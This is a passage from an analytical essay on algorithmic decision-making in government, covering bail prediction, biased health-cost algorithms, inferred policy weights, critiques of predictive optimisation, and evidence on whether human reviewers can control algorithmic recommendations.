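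If the company used machine learning, an investigator can examine two programs. A "screener" scores the applicants. A "trainer" produced the screener by searching past data for the rule that best predicts some outcome. To find out how the screener treats women, the investigator can run it twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's sex. She could not learn this by reading the screener's code, and she could not rerun a manager's decision in the same way. She can also examine three choices that people made for the trainer: the outcome to predict, the information it could use about each applicant, and the past cases it learned from. If the company chose sales revenue as the outcome, and its managers had always given men the richest territories, she can train a new screener on a fairer outcome and see how much of the gap between men and women disappears.

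Kleinberg and colleagues think these benefits depend on regulation. Companies would have to store the training data and every other component, and let investigators experiment with them. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

Kleinberg and colleagues also expect algorithms to force institutions to say what they want. If admitting more minority students would mean accepting lower first-year grades, an algorithm can estimate how much lower, and the college must then decide what it will accept. Busuioc similarly thinks people find out what conduct is acceptable only when trade-offs are open to questioning and debate. But she wants public bodies to prefer models that people can understand, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues are content to test an opaque one from outside. Their approach could work for a hiring tool that an investigator can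 run thousands of times, but a minister defending a single budget in parliament would be better off with a model she can explain.

### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence that human judgement can be improved on comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). New York judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In less serious cases, the law allows them to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk. In the study's headline results, "crime" means this failure to appear.

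Comparing the model with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers addressed this partly by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They took the defendants lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and had the model choose which of them to jail as well. The model could match the crime reduction that stricter judges achieved while jailing only 48 per cent as many additional people.

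They then simulated a rule that ranked all defendants by predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, crime would fall by up to 24.7 per cent. With the same amount of crime, the jail rate would fall by up to 41.9 per cent. Under the worst possible assumption, that every jailed defendant would have offended if released, the reductions were still 14.4 and 18.5 per cent, respectively. The simulations used past cases and do not show what would happen if judges received the predictions.

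The same model produces both results. Someone has to decide whether to use its accuracy to jail fewer people, reduce crime, or do some of both. Judges also make this choice whenever they decide how much risk is too much, but they do not have to write down a figure.

The bail study warns that a judge may look worse than the model only because she is pursuing aims the model leaves out, such as reducing violent crime or racial inequality. The researchers checked some of these aims and found that their rule could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, as well as racial disparities. They could not check every aim a judge might have. A defendant can lose his job or his home after a few days in jail, and a judge who released a risky defendant for that reason has not necessarily made a mistake.

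Later work on the same data tried to separate mistakes from differences in values. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied the economist Ashesh Rambachan's test of whether a judge's decisions could be the best available to someone who predicts risk accurately and has some additional information. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan analysed 758,027 decisions and found that at least 32 per cent of the judges failed the test. Some set of preferences could explain the other judges' decisions, but passing the test does not show that they predicted well. A defendant still cannot find out what those preferences were, a problem that an explicit objective is supposed to solve.

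Explicit figures can also clear up a confusion about race. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle worries that a bail algorithm might shrink the jail population and yet recommend jail for a higher proportion of people from minorities. About nine in ten of New York's jail inmates were Black or Hispanic. If the city jailed 580 people instead of 1,000, and all 580 were Black or Hispanic, their share would rise from about 90% to 100%, but their number would fall by more than a third, from about 900 to 580. People can reasonably disagree about whether the share or the number matters more, but they need both figures to have that argument.

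### Cost as a stand-in for need

American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used example by comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients in the top 3 per cent of risk scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

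At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The software had no information about race. Its makers designed it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups, so a check against that objective would have found little wrong. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions made Black patients look healthier than they were. The likely reasons for the lower spending include trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices.

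Black patients were 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent. To test the effect of different objectives, they trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome.

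| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of Black patients. It also finds fewer of the expensive patients, so it is less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. A hospital board that saw this table could choose between the two targets knowingly and defend its choice afterwards.

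The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, keeping the rest of the model the same, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

The doctors had corrected much less. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given a statistically indistinguishable 18.3 per cent, while choosing the sickest of them would have given 26.9 per cent. In this case, changing the objective was far more effective than relying on doctors to notice what was wrong with it.

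### Working out the weights behind a policy

Many policies have no written objective, only a rule about who gets help. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, show how to infer from such a rule how much weight it gives to different people. If a programme puts one family ahead of another, the ranking alone does not show whether the first family would gain more or its gains count for more.

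Suppose a programme ranks an indigenous family that would gain 200 pesos ahead of a non-indigenous family that would gain 100. This makes sense as long as a peso for the indigenous family counts for more than half as much as a peso for the other. The programme also ranks an indigenous family that would gain 150 pesos behind a non-indigenous family that would gain 120, which makes sense only if the indigenous family's peso counts for less than 0.8 of the other's. Together, the two comparisons put the weight on indigenous families between 0.5 and 0.8, and thousands more comparisons would narrow that range.

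The full method has to cope with several kinds of benefit and with errors in the ranking. An analyst first decides which benefits to count and which characteristics, such as income or family size, might earn a household special treatment. She then uses a randomised trial to estimate how much each type of household gains. The model assumes that the programme ranks households by

*weight × (gain in consumption + value of other gains + a fixed value for being in the programme)*

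and a computer searches for the weights and values that make the actual ranking most likely.

Björkegren and colleagues applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month if they saw a doctor or sent their children to school. The government had chosen at random which of 506 villages would start first, so the researchers could measure the payments' effects. They studied 6,642 households with children. The programme's ranking was consistent with weighting Indigenous households 11.7 per cent lower than others, even though it placed them 47 per cent higher, because they gained much more from the money. With equal weights, they would have had far higher priority.

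Probably nobody decided to count indigenous families for less. Officials classified families as poor by their income, approximated that classification from things like housing and occupation, and took the lists to village meetings. None of those steps involved estimating how much a family would gain. A parliament that learned of the 11.7 per cent figure could ask the ministry whether it intended this and, if not, why it had not checked. Under the scoring formula the government introduced in 2003, the estimated weights for indigenous and other families were about equal.

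Some Mexicans might defend the original weight. When the researchers surveyed 315 residents in 2021, the answers implied a weight on indigenous households about 6 per cent lower, though the margin of error included no difference. The respondents were computer users, who may have little in common with the villagers in the programme. A forum can still compare the policy with the survey results.

Equal weights also need justification, as in the example of the hundred training places. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same point about any system that maximises an unweighted average, including average accuracy.

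The method has limits that matter if a forum wants to use it to assign blame. It assumes the policy places no value on any benefit the analyst leaves out, so an analyst can repeat the ministry's mistake. An implied weight may also come from a false belief, such as officials thinking every family would gain the same amount. The trial has to cover people the policy would exclude as well as those it helps. Few governments run such trials, and a minister who closes 35 day centres at once leaves nothing to compare them with. The researchers were still developing the approach in a later version, *What Do Policies Value?* (2025).

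### When nobody can read the objective

Agencies and their suppliers often do not disclose objectives. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source only because they had the software's inputs and knew what it predicted, information that outside researchers seldom have. Supporters of explicit objectives have to concede that an undisclosed objective is no easier to judge than a manager's private reasons, and that its apparent precision may make people less likely to question it.

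An audit office could overcome part of this secrecy by inferring the weights. It would need the final ranking, some facts about the people in it and a trial, but not the supplier's code. This could work for a benefits score, but it would be much less useful for a policy that the government adopts once for the whole country.

A language model that advises ministers may have no explicit policy objective to disclose. Engineers train such a model to continue text and then to produce answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. If the minister asks it how best to divide her budget, its answer implies some rate of exchange between hospital admissions and relatives' jobs, but nobody wrote that rate down. In this respect the model is more like a human adviser than like the hospital software.

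Her officials could try to measure the rate using the Mexican survey's method of offering a series of choices and noting where the answer switches. Merging the centres prevents 600 more admissions than keeping them. If the model recommends the merger when 200 relatives would have to give up work, but not when 300 would, its recommendations imply that each relative's job is worth between two and three admissions. The result might change with the wording of the question or the next version of the model, and the model might not apply the same rate to a real budget. This uncertainty is another reason to follow Schmitz and Bryson and leave the weighing to elected politicians.

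### Agreements that depend on vagueness

Ministers may be unable to agree on a rate. Coyle argues that many policies exist only because their supporters never had to agree on a purpose. For example, people who disagree about whether prison should punish or reform can still agree on sentencing guidelines. An algorithm needs a precise objective, so using an algorithm can reopen a dispute that politicians had sensibly left unresolved.

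Her best example is emergency lending to businesses during the pandemic. Suppose one party in a coalition wants to save jobs and the other wants the loans repaid. They can agree to lend to any firm that has lost 30 per cent of its revenue without either giving up its aim. But if they have money for only 1,000 firms and ask a system to pick the best of 3,000 applicants, they must define "best". They may then find they have no agreement, in which case no firm gets a loan.

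Officials running the vague scheme must still choose among the 3,000 firms. If they lend to the first 1,000 to apply, the money will tend to go to firms with accountants who can fill in forms quickly, which neither party wanted. Leaving the aim unstated helped the parties agree, but it harmed the firms that lost out, without their knowledge. The parties could have compromised openly instead, by giving jobs and repayments equal weight or setting aside half the money for each. That would be hard, because opponents could easily attack a party for publicly accepting £20,000 of bad debt for each job saved.

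Coyle also uses England's exam grades to show what happens when a government does not state its aims publicly. But the people in charge had Williamson's written instruction and a warning about fast-improving schools, and they still went ahead, so a written objective helps only if someone with the power to change it asks who will lose from it.

Coyle accepts that clearer objectives might be healthy for democracies in the long run, and that they cause little difficulty where everyone wants the same thing, as when a bank and its customers both want to stop fraud. She doubts that clearer objectives will settle much in policing or welfare, where many people do not trust the institution that sets them. Some of those people would object to any weight the institution proposed, because they think the right at stake should not be weighed at all.

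## The position that some decisions should not be optimised

People who object to any weight at all think the mistake was to treat a political question as a technical one and give it to a system that requires a single score. A fairer weight would not have satisfied them, nor would a better explanation of the one the minister used, and for them questioning her afterwards comes too late. Some critics reach this conclusion because the systems work badly, while others would object even if the systems worked perfectly.

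### Seven flaws

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case that the systems work badly. It criticises a narrower practice than its title suggests. A college practises predictive optimisation if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score does not count, and neither does training a model to copy the college's admissions officers.

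One hypothetical example of the danger is an American state that abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone can have a licence if they pass a driving test and a model rates them unlikely to crash. Accidents fall at first. But the model gives better ratings to people in wealthy neighbourhoods, so families move there to help their children pass. Teenagers who pass take more risks because they believe they are safe drivers, and those who fail cannot find out why.

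Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that they think no technical fix can remove.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra help would be wasted on her |
| The proxy differs from the goal | Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record arrests |
| The data come from different people | In some places that used one American bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data |
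| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Groups fare differently | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a well-calibrated score cannot give both the same rate of false alarms |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | The Netherlands wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, many because of incorrect data they could not challenge |
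| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving them less reason to look after their kidneys |

Each flaw arises from a step that every developer of such a system has to take, such as choosing what to predict, so Wang and colleagues expect the flaws to recur. They looked for all seven flaws in eight important systems and found some evidence of each flaw in every system. In 34 of the 56 cases, however, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, including all seven cases for a life insurance product. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak evidence to secretive developers and a shortage of research, which may be right, but a developer's secrecy does not show that its product is flawed.

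Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that developers and the bodies that use their systems should have to show how they avoid each flaw, rather than critics having to prove harm each time. Their 2023 draft called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". The journal version (2024) says that it fails "on its own terms", but still puts the burden of proof on developers.

There is a good case for moving the burden to agencies even if some of the 56 findings are weak. An agency that scores families for the risk of child abuse can obtain test results and records that the families will never see, and it can answer questions about the scoring before anyone is harmed. Wang and colleagues provide 27 questions for this purpose, and a parliamentary committee could put them to an agency before the agency signs a contract.

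Supporters of prediction reply that some decisions require only a prediction, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Kleinberg and co-authors applied this idea to hip and knee replacements, which do little for patients who die within a year. By their estimate, giving the riskiest tenth of the operations to healthier patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also delay treatment for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that for every futile operation avoided, nearly four patients would wait because of a wrong prediction. The operations would still go to other people who need them, so the plan might do more good overall. The model's accuracy cannot settle whether that justifies making the 38,533 wait.

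### Why a fair system can still be wrong

Critics often criticise these systems for treating groups unequally. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that this focus is too narrow. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the risk-scoring tool COMPAS had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for White ones. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no difference. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, based on a score those people could barely understand or challenge. Equal error rates would not settle the old dispute over whether a state may do that.

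A fairness audit does not show that a system works. Narayanan points out that companies advertise hiring tools that have passed bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders test whether the tools predict job performance. One tool gave a job applicant's video a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

Sometimes a disparity is real, but people disagree about how much of it to correct. In 2016 White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. The case raises the question of how far a delivery company must make up for a history of segregation. Narayanan says scholars can produce a definition of fairness to support almost any answer, and that the dispute belongs in democratic politics, by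 which he means public debate as well as elections.

The same reasoning applies to the day centres. If the closures made relatives in every ethnic group give up work at the same rate, a bias audit would find nothing wrong.

### Values without a common scale

Some losses are difficult to include in any objective. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system where to build a reservoir to raise incomes the most. The best site would add £40 million a year to incomes in a poor region, but would flood a hill where a minority community has buried its dead for centuries.

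An analyst who wants to include the hill needs a figure for it. She could ask the community what payment it would accept, but many members might refuse to answer, and some would find the question insulting. If she enters zero, the hill does not count. If she gives it unlimited value, the ministry could not flood it even to save a city from running out of drinking water.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a minister has thought hard and cannot say that either the hill or the £40 million is worth more. If they were exactly equal, adding £1 million would make the money worth more. If she still cannot choose, they were not equal, and Raz concludes that the two values have no common measure. An economist might reply that she is just unsure of the hill's value and would put it between £20 million and £80 million, but it is hard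 to think what further evidence would narrow that range.

Even a minister who can choose between policies may be unable to say in advance how much weight each value should get. Narayanan draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials discover what they value by comparing particular policies. They may prefer one value to another in one decision and reverse that preference when it would require a greater sacrifice. The minister might flood one of thirty sacred sites but refuse to flood the last. A more complex objective could increase the weight given to the sites as they disappear, but somebody would have to decide beforehand how quickly it should rise.

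Supporters of explicit objectives will say that she cannot avoid assigning a weight, because refusing the reservoir implies that the hill is worth more than £40 million a year. That describes her choice accurately, but she need not have reasoned that way. She may have refused because of a promise to the community, and she does not have to apply the same figure to the next hill.

Narayanan accepts some uses of numbers. He praises a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. Quantifying the trade-off therefore helped the case for liberty. But the respondents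 were comparing harms they might suffer themselves, whereas most people in a national survey about the hill would be valuing somebody else's loss.

### Good results without permission

Even if the reservoir is the right decision by any reasonable standard, the community can still object that nobody consulted it. John Danaher, who later defended some responsibility gaps, made a related argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms structure and constrain decisions. He worries that people will no longer be able to take part in public decisions or understand them, even if the results improve. He compares this to rule by experts, which many philosophers reject even if experts would govern better.

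The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that many machine-learning systems are a means of governing people. In Wang and colleagues' summary, he holds that this use of power must be legitimate, and that legitimacy requires a kind of openness that depends on explanations. On that view, the ministry would owe people an explanation even if the reservoir made everyone richer.

Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a theory of legitimacy. They say only that a system must, at a minimum, be as accurate, fair and efficient as its makers claim. A good enough system could therefore meet their objection, but better technology alone would not meet Danaher's or Lazar's.

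An elected government can partly answer the complaint about procedure by having parliament authorise the objective. If members of parliament heard the community, debated the weight given to the hill and voted for it, the complaint would be much weaker. The community might still say that a majority had no right to flood its graves, but it could say the same of a decision made without a computer. The argument from consent is therefore strongest against objectives that officials or contractors choose without telling anyone.

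### Values laundering

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) shares this concern but is more hopeful about AI. He thinks American government has become too complicated for courts, Congress and the public to oversee. A recent change to one air-pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page introduction. He wants a "scrutable" state, in which outsiders can understand why an agency made a decision and who is responsible for it. AI could help by answering a legislator's questions about those 200 pages.

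Caputo would rely on AI more for some decisions than for others. It could do a lot to help officials apply settled criteria to benefit claims. On technical rules, such as air-quality standards, it could make the evidence easier to check. He sees the greatest danger in conflicts between values, such as privacy and security, where he warns of "values laundering", in which officials hide a moral choice behind an algorithm's apparent neutrality and later blame the machine for the result. Caputo notes that critics have accused scientific advisers of something similar. Rehak (2025) goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown* and finds political decisions in all uses of AI.

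For these conflicts, Caputo wants AI to set out the trade-offs, identify who would gain and lose under each policy, and leave the choice to democratic institutions. If a system's behaviour depends on a weight or a tolerated error rate, the agency would have to record how it set that figure. In the reservoir case, the system might show parliament four possible sites, with the income each would bring and the homes and graves it would flood, without ranking them overall.

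This is still a proposal, and it would give a lot of power to whoever prepares the list. If the system has no record of the graves, or labels them a "moderate cultural impact", parliament may never discuss them. Caputo recognises that an agency could play down the drawbacks of its favourite option. He would require it to present credible alternatives and the best arguments for them, and have an independent body check samples of the information the system gives people. He also accepts that legislators sometimes prefer to let an agency decide so that they can blame it later. A clear list of trade-offs would make this harder to excuse, but it would not force them to vote.

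### What ranking does when resources are scarce

How an agency ranks people can also create inequalities that a more accurate model would not remove. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules for sharing out a scarce resource. Under a strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the first category before anyone in the second, while a weighted rule gives each category a fixed share.

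Moon and Guha's main result compares different groups of people within those categories. If 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get help, the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. If a larger budget raises each rate by one percentage point, the gap is still 39 points but the ratio falls to about 20. Moon and Guha show that when resources are very scarce, strict ranking can make this ratio extremely large. A weighted rule keeps it fairly steady, because every category gets something from the start.

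The shelter population of a large North American city in October 2024 shows how a housing rule can favour a group it never mentions. If there were permanent housing for only 5 per cent of residents and families came before single adults, refugee claimants would have a 5.5 per cent chance of housing and everyone else 4.4 per cent. The difference is only about one percentage point, but it makes refugee claimants' chances 26 per cent higher. Giving 70 per cent of the housing to families and 30 per cent to single adults would reduce that advantage to 13 per cent.

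This is weaker evidence against optimisation than it may seem. The population figures are real, but Moon and Guha chose the weights arbitrarily and simulated both rules. They argue that people waiting for a home will notice the ratio more than the one-point gap, which is plausible, but the shelter data do not record how anyone felt. A council could also adopt a "families first" rule without a computer. Moon and Guha say they are not trying to discredit prioritisation, but their result does show that a model that better identified who belongs in the first category would not settle whether that category should take everything.

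### Dividing a budget anyway

The obvious reply to all these critics is that refusing to optimise hurts people too. If the ministry leaves the hill alone, the region stays poor. A benefits office that rejects a model may go back to relying on officials who treat similar cases differently. Governments still have to allocate their budgets, and the people who lose out are not protected by a decision not to calculate who they are.

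Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They say a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause other serious harms. They also suggest replacements, such as a partial lottery, which picks at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. In the example of the hundred training places, a lottery with equal numbers of applicants from the city and the region would give about 50 places to each. Everyone would have a chance, but two or three more people would stay out of work than under the all-city plan. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries would suit bail decisions, where equal treatment matters more.

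A short list of categories can also replace optimisation. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers, older people and essential workers. Wang and colleagues admire this approach because it could protect vulnerable people and also reward health workers for the risks they had taken. People could also understand the rules, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come.

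Vaccinating the oldest people first may have led to more deaths. Narayanan cites a study that argued that starting with the most socially active people would save vastly more lives. He points out that such a policy might reward people for mixing during a pandemic and neglect a duty to protect the frail. Those are serious objections, but anyone who relies on them should be prepared to say how many additional deaths they would accept.

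The budget for grants may also not be fixed, because prediction costs money. Suppose a ministry has £10 million for grants of £1,000. With a simple rule, it can make 10,000 grants, and 7,000 of them (70 per cent) reach the neediest families. If it spends £2 million on data and a model, it can make only 8,000 grants. If 85 per cent of those reach the neediest families, the ministry helps 6,800 of them, fewer than with the simple rule. At 90 per cent it would help 7,200, and the model would be worth buying. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, helping more people does more good than choosing them more precisely.

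### Which decisions the argument reaches

The seven flaws apply to predictions about individuals. Wang and colleagues exclude software that sends police patrols to particular districts because it makes no decisions about individuals. A cabinet adviser that assesses bills would fall outside their definition for the same reason. Some of the flaws, such as a poor proxy, can also affect policy advice, but the eight case studies do not show how often.

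Wang and colleagues demand more justification for systems that fit their definition when a public body makes the decision, when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Jailing someone before trial meets all four conditions, while a travel agency's advertising to people it predicts might want a holiday meets none and so needs less justification.

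The arguments about values and consent apply more directly to policy advice, because a policy binds people who never had a case of their own. They matter most when a decision is hard to reverse and the people who lose would reject the terms of the comparison, as with the hill. They matter much less when a ministry times traffic lights or schedules building repairs, unless the schedule always puts the same district last.

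Like Schmitz and Bryson's framework, these arguments still allow a minister to ask a system to estimate consequences. If the system gives her separate figures for hospital admissions and relatives' jobs, she has to weigh the two herself, and she cannot tell parliament that the plan had the highest score.

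## Can an official who reviews a recommendation control it?

Many governments already require a person to consider an algorithm's output before it affects anyone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for some kind of human oversight. An official who reviews a recommendation can fairly answer for the result if she controls it, and people who trust existing institutions tend to assume she does. If she doesn't, a forum that questions only her will learn little about why the harm happened.

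### What 41 policies assume

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen emphasise that officials are free to depart from a recommendation. The other seven call for "meaningful" review, which broadly means that the reviewer can overrule the system, understands how it works and considers other evidence. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, and Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that human oversight achieves its intended aims.

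An agency can easily evade a rule against wholly automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Green thinks that more serious review also has problems. Agencies adopt these systems because they predict better than the staff do, then ask the same staff to spot the bad predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green also argues that the promise of a human reviewer makes faulty systems look safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when passing sentence. It worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it insisted that judges keep their discretion and see a list of warnings. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences. If the court did not trust the scores, it could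 have kept them out of the courtroom until they improved.

Blame can then fall on the reviewer. After Detroit's police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The two officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes people in their position, who take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

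### What people do with wrong advice

Newer experiments test advice from language models. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from charities in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect suggestions, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

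Caseworkers got 49 per cent of the questions right alone and 70 per cent with the chatbot's suggestions. That average doesn't show how they did when the chatbot was wrong, so this table covers the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
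| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Only four of these questions were easy, so the figures in the top row are the least certain. Still, wrong advice did the most damage on questions where caseworkers already knew the answer. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, missing about a third of the hard questions even when the chatbot was never wrong.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good chatbots and bad ones. The rejections mostly reflected how inclined each caseworker was to agree, though an auditor might take them as a sign of independent judgement.

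*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 questions where human judgement mattered most. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. In those cases, people adopted the wrong answer more often than not.

Advising a cabinet is more like management consulting than like answering a quiz about food stamps. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a problem outside the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. Current models can do much that the one in the trial could not, but a minister, like the consultants, may not know which problems the system handles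 badly.

Training or motivation seems to help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave wrong advice on easy tasks to members of the American public and to US Army cadets at West Point. It estimated that the public would follow the wrong advice 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had tested paid online participants on subjects they knew nothing about. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

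Civil servants may defer to algorithms less than people fear, but still follow them for bad reasons. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The 605 people in the first study were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In the second study, the 904 participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. Whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm again made no significant difference.

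When the two researchers repeated the work with 1,345 civil servants, the selective adherence disappeared. The Netherlands had recently been through its welfare fraud scandal, which they suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, how well officials review a recommendation depends partly on whether anyone has recently been held accountable for a bad one.

### Officials who overruled the machine

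The best evidence that reviewers can catch real errors comes from a technical fault in a tool used by a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which uses hundreds of items from public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the call.

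For a time, the tool received some wrong inputs, such as a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Most of the errors were small, so the study is weaker evidence about a system that goes badly wrong. The setting also favoured the reviewers, who had heard the call and could look up the family's records, and so had evidence that the score did not reflect. The researchers had asked the caseworkers in Los Angeles to rely on memory alone. That difference may explain much of the contrast between the two results.

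An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency also suggests that people close to the work know things an algorithm doesn't. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly varied whether a manager or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Replacing the managers with the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The managers were assigning cases rather than reviewing an algorithm's proposals, but their knowledge would also have been lost in a review that gave them no way to use it.

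American judges often overrule risk scores, and Green counts this as evidence against human oversight. Judges in several places have detained people a tool recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a tool's recommendations at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

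A study of sentencing in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which Green cites, complicates the verdict. Judges there gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who overrides a score for that reason understands the risk and is pursuing an aim that the score omits. Harsher treatment of Black defendants has no such justification. A forum therefore has to ask what the official was trying to achieve before judging an override. Auditors who count every departure from the score as an error have already accepted the system's objective.

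### How much review catches

Suppose a benefits agency's system makes 1,000 recommendations a year, 50 of which would harm the people concerned. The reviewing official catches 40 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Harmful recommendations | Sound recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| She overrides | 20 | about 48 |
| She accepts | 30 | about 902 |

She does far better than chance, since overriding 68 recommendations at random would catch only three or four of the harmful ones. But most of her overrides are mistakes, and she still approves 30 harmful recommendations.

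Whether the agency should keep the reviewing official depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If a harmful recommendation would make a family lose its home, and a wrong override would delay a payment by a week, she is well worth her salary. If the two mistakes are about equally damaging, her review does more damage than it prevents. Her review prevents as much damage as it causes when a harmful recommendation does about 2.4 times as much damage as a wrong override.

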